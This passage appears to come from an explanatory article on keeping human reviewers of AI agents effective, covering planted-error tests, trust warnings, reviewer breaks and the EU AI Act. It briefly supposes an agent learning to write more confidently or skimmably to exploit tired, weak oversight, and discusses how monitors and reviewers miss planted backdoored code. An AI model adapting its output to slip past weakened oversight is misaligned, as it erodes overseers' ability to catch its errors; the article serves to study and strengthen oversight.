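The planted items also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. Some showed a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, and others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the tests may score well without being good at finding weapons, and may even start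 looking for badly edited images. Overseers could likewise recognise a planted dangerous command as a test if it has nothing to do with the agent's task.

Becker and colleagues cite research which found that detection rose at real airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how large the benefit is.

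### Has anyone planted errors for the overseers of AI agents?

Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure how well people review, not to make them more attentive. Players of the scalex.dev game saw dangerous commands far more often and caught more of them, but they knew to expect threats.

Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a planted-flaw test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. They propose planting flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout an AI company's internal agent activity and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. This would measure monitors and reviewers together, which matters because a monitor that flags 90% of flaws achieves little if its reviewers dismiss most of the flags.

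*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that employers use planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. It acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know their job depends on the results also have a reason to refuse anything doubtful, so a company would have to track how many harmless actions they refuse as well.

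### Warning people when they trust too much

A system can also watch for misplaced trust and warn people about it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect a photograph themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% in a storm. People who inspected the photographs themselves were right more than 80% of the time in either weather. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's reliability.

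If someone kept choosing the drone during the storm, the system treated this as overtrust and gave a warning. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no warning.

The constant indicator had little effect by itself. Without a warning, people inspected 15% of the checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant increase. With the written message, the share rose from 17% to 63%. People who saw it also told potholes from clear road better during the storm than the unwarned group did (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38). The other three warnings had smaller effects, and none of those groups differed significantly from the unwarned group during the storm.

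Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% with no warning, but the differences between the five groups were not significant. A gap of about this size is expected if people are right 88% of the time and the drone 50%, because inspecting 63% of checkpoints by hand then gives an accuracy of 74%, and inspecting 22% gives 58%. The effect on accuracy is therefore probably real, but the experiment was too small to confirm it, with only six storm checkpoints per person. It also excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

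It's less clear that the message improved anyone's trust. It told people that their choice was bad, and they may just have followed the advice. The experiment ended during the storm, so it couldn't show whether they would have gone back to the drone when the weather cleared, as someone with well-calibrated trust should.

To give these warnings, the system also needed information about when the drone was unreliable. Okamura and Yamada could supply it because they controlled the weather in their experiment. A coding agent that could identify its likely errors could simply ask about them. Its overseer most needs warnings about the errors it doesn't predict, and warnings based on the agent's own confidence would miss those.

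### Later work on trust warnings

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examined the effects of telling people that an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Most participants given this information could tell that the AI was overconfident or underconfident, but they then trusted its predictions less and used it too little. A warning about overtrust can therefore make people distrust the AI, which also leads to worse decisions.

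Several researchers have tried to time the warnings better. Pred-RC, described in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, shows the AI's confidence only when it predicts that this will usefully change how much someone relies on the AI. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) proposes predicting overtrust one step ahead and warning people just before it occurs, but leaves open what the system should do if they ignore the warning. If the system repeats it, people may tune it out, as they do permission prompts.

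*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for such systems that works with language models. It estimates how much the user trusts the system (H) and how trustworthy the system is (M), then calculates the gap, H − M. If the gap exceeds a chosen threshold in either direction, the testbed warns the user and sends an instruction to the language model. For example, if H is 0.9, M is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.1, the gap of 0.2 counts as overtrust. A lower threshold suits riskier work but produces more warnings. The hard part is estimating M, and a system that overrates its own trustworthiness will fail to warn users who trust it too much.

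### Breaks, practice and separate reviewers

Employers can also change reviewers' working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and regular work without AI so that reviewers keep their skills. These measures don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. The paper draws them from research on other kinds of automation and doesn't test them with AI agents. Breaks may not help much if reviewers have learned that the prompts never matter.

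The paper also recommends that the person who approves an action not benefit from its approval. Most users of coding agents don't meet this condition. A developer who needs the new database running by Friday has a reason to approve anything that keeps the agent working. A colleague with no stake in the deadline might be stricter, but would take longer to understand each request, and the company would have to pay for that time.

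It also proposes that companies record whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, on the theory that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. It would also have them record whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. That could be a sign that the agent has learned to adapt to weak oversight, although an agent might also write more simply to help a tired reader.

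### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. It argues that developers and employers should share the work of making oversight possible, with developers building in support for careful review and employers providing training and rest.

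Awareness of automation bias is a weak goal if it doesn't change what people do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. A provider could add a notice about the bias to every prompt without helping anyone catch another error. Testing overseers with planted errors would give a regulator better evidence, because it measures which errors they stop.

Regulators in other fields already require such tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the regulator knows, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. They want AI companies to run similar tests on their most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, and report the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people override. They caution that such tests probably overstate how many flaws people catch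 in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.
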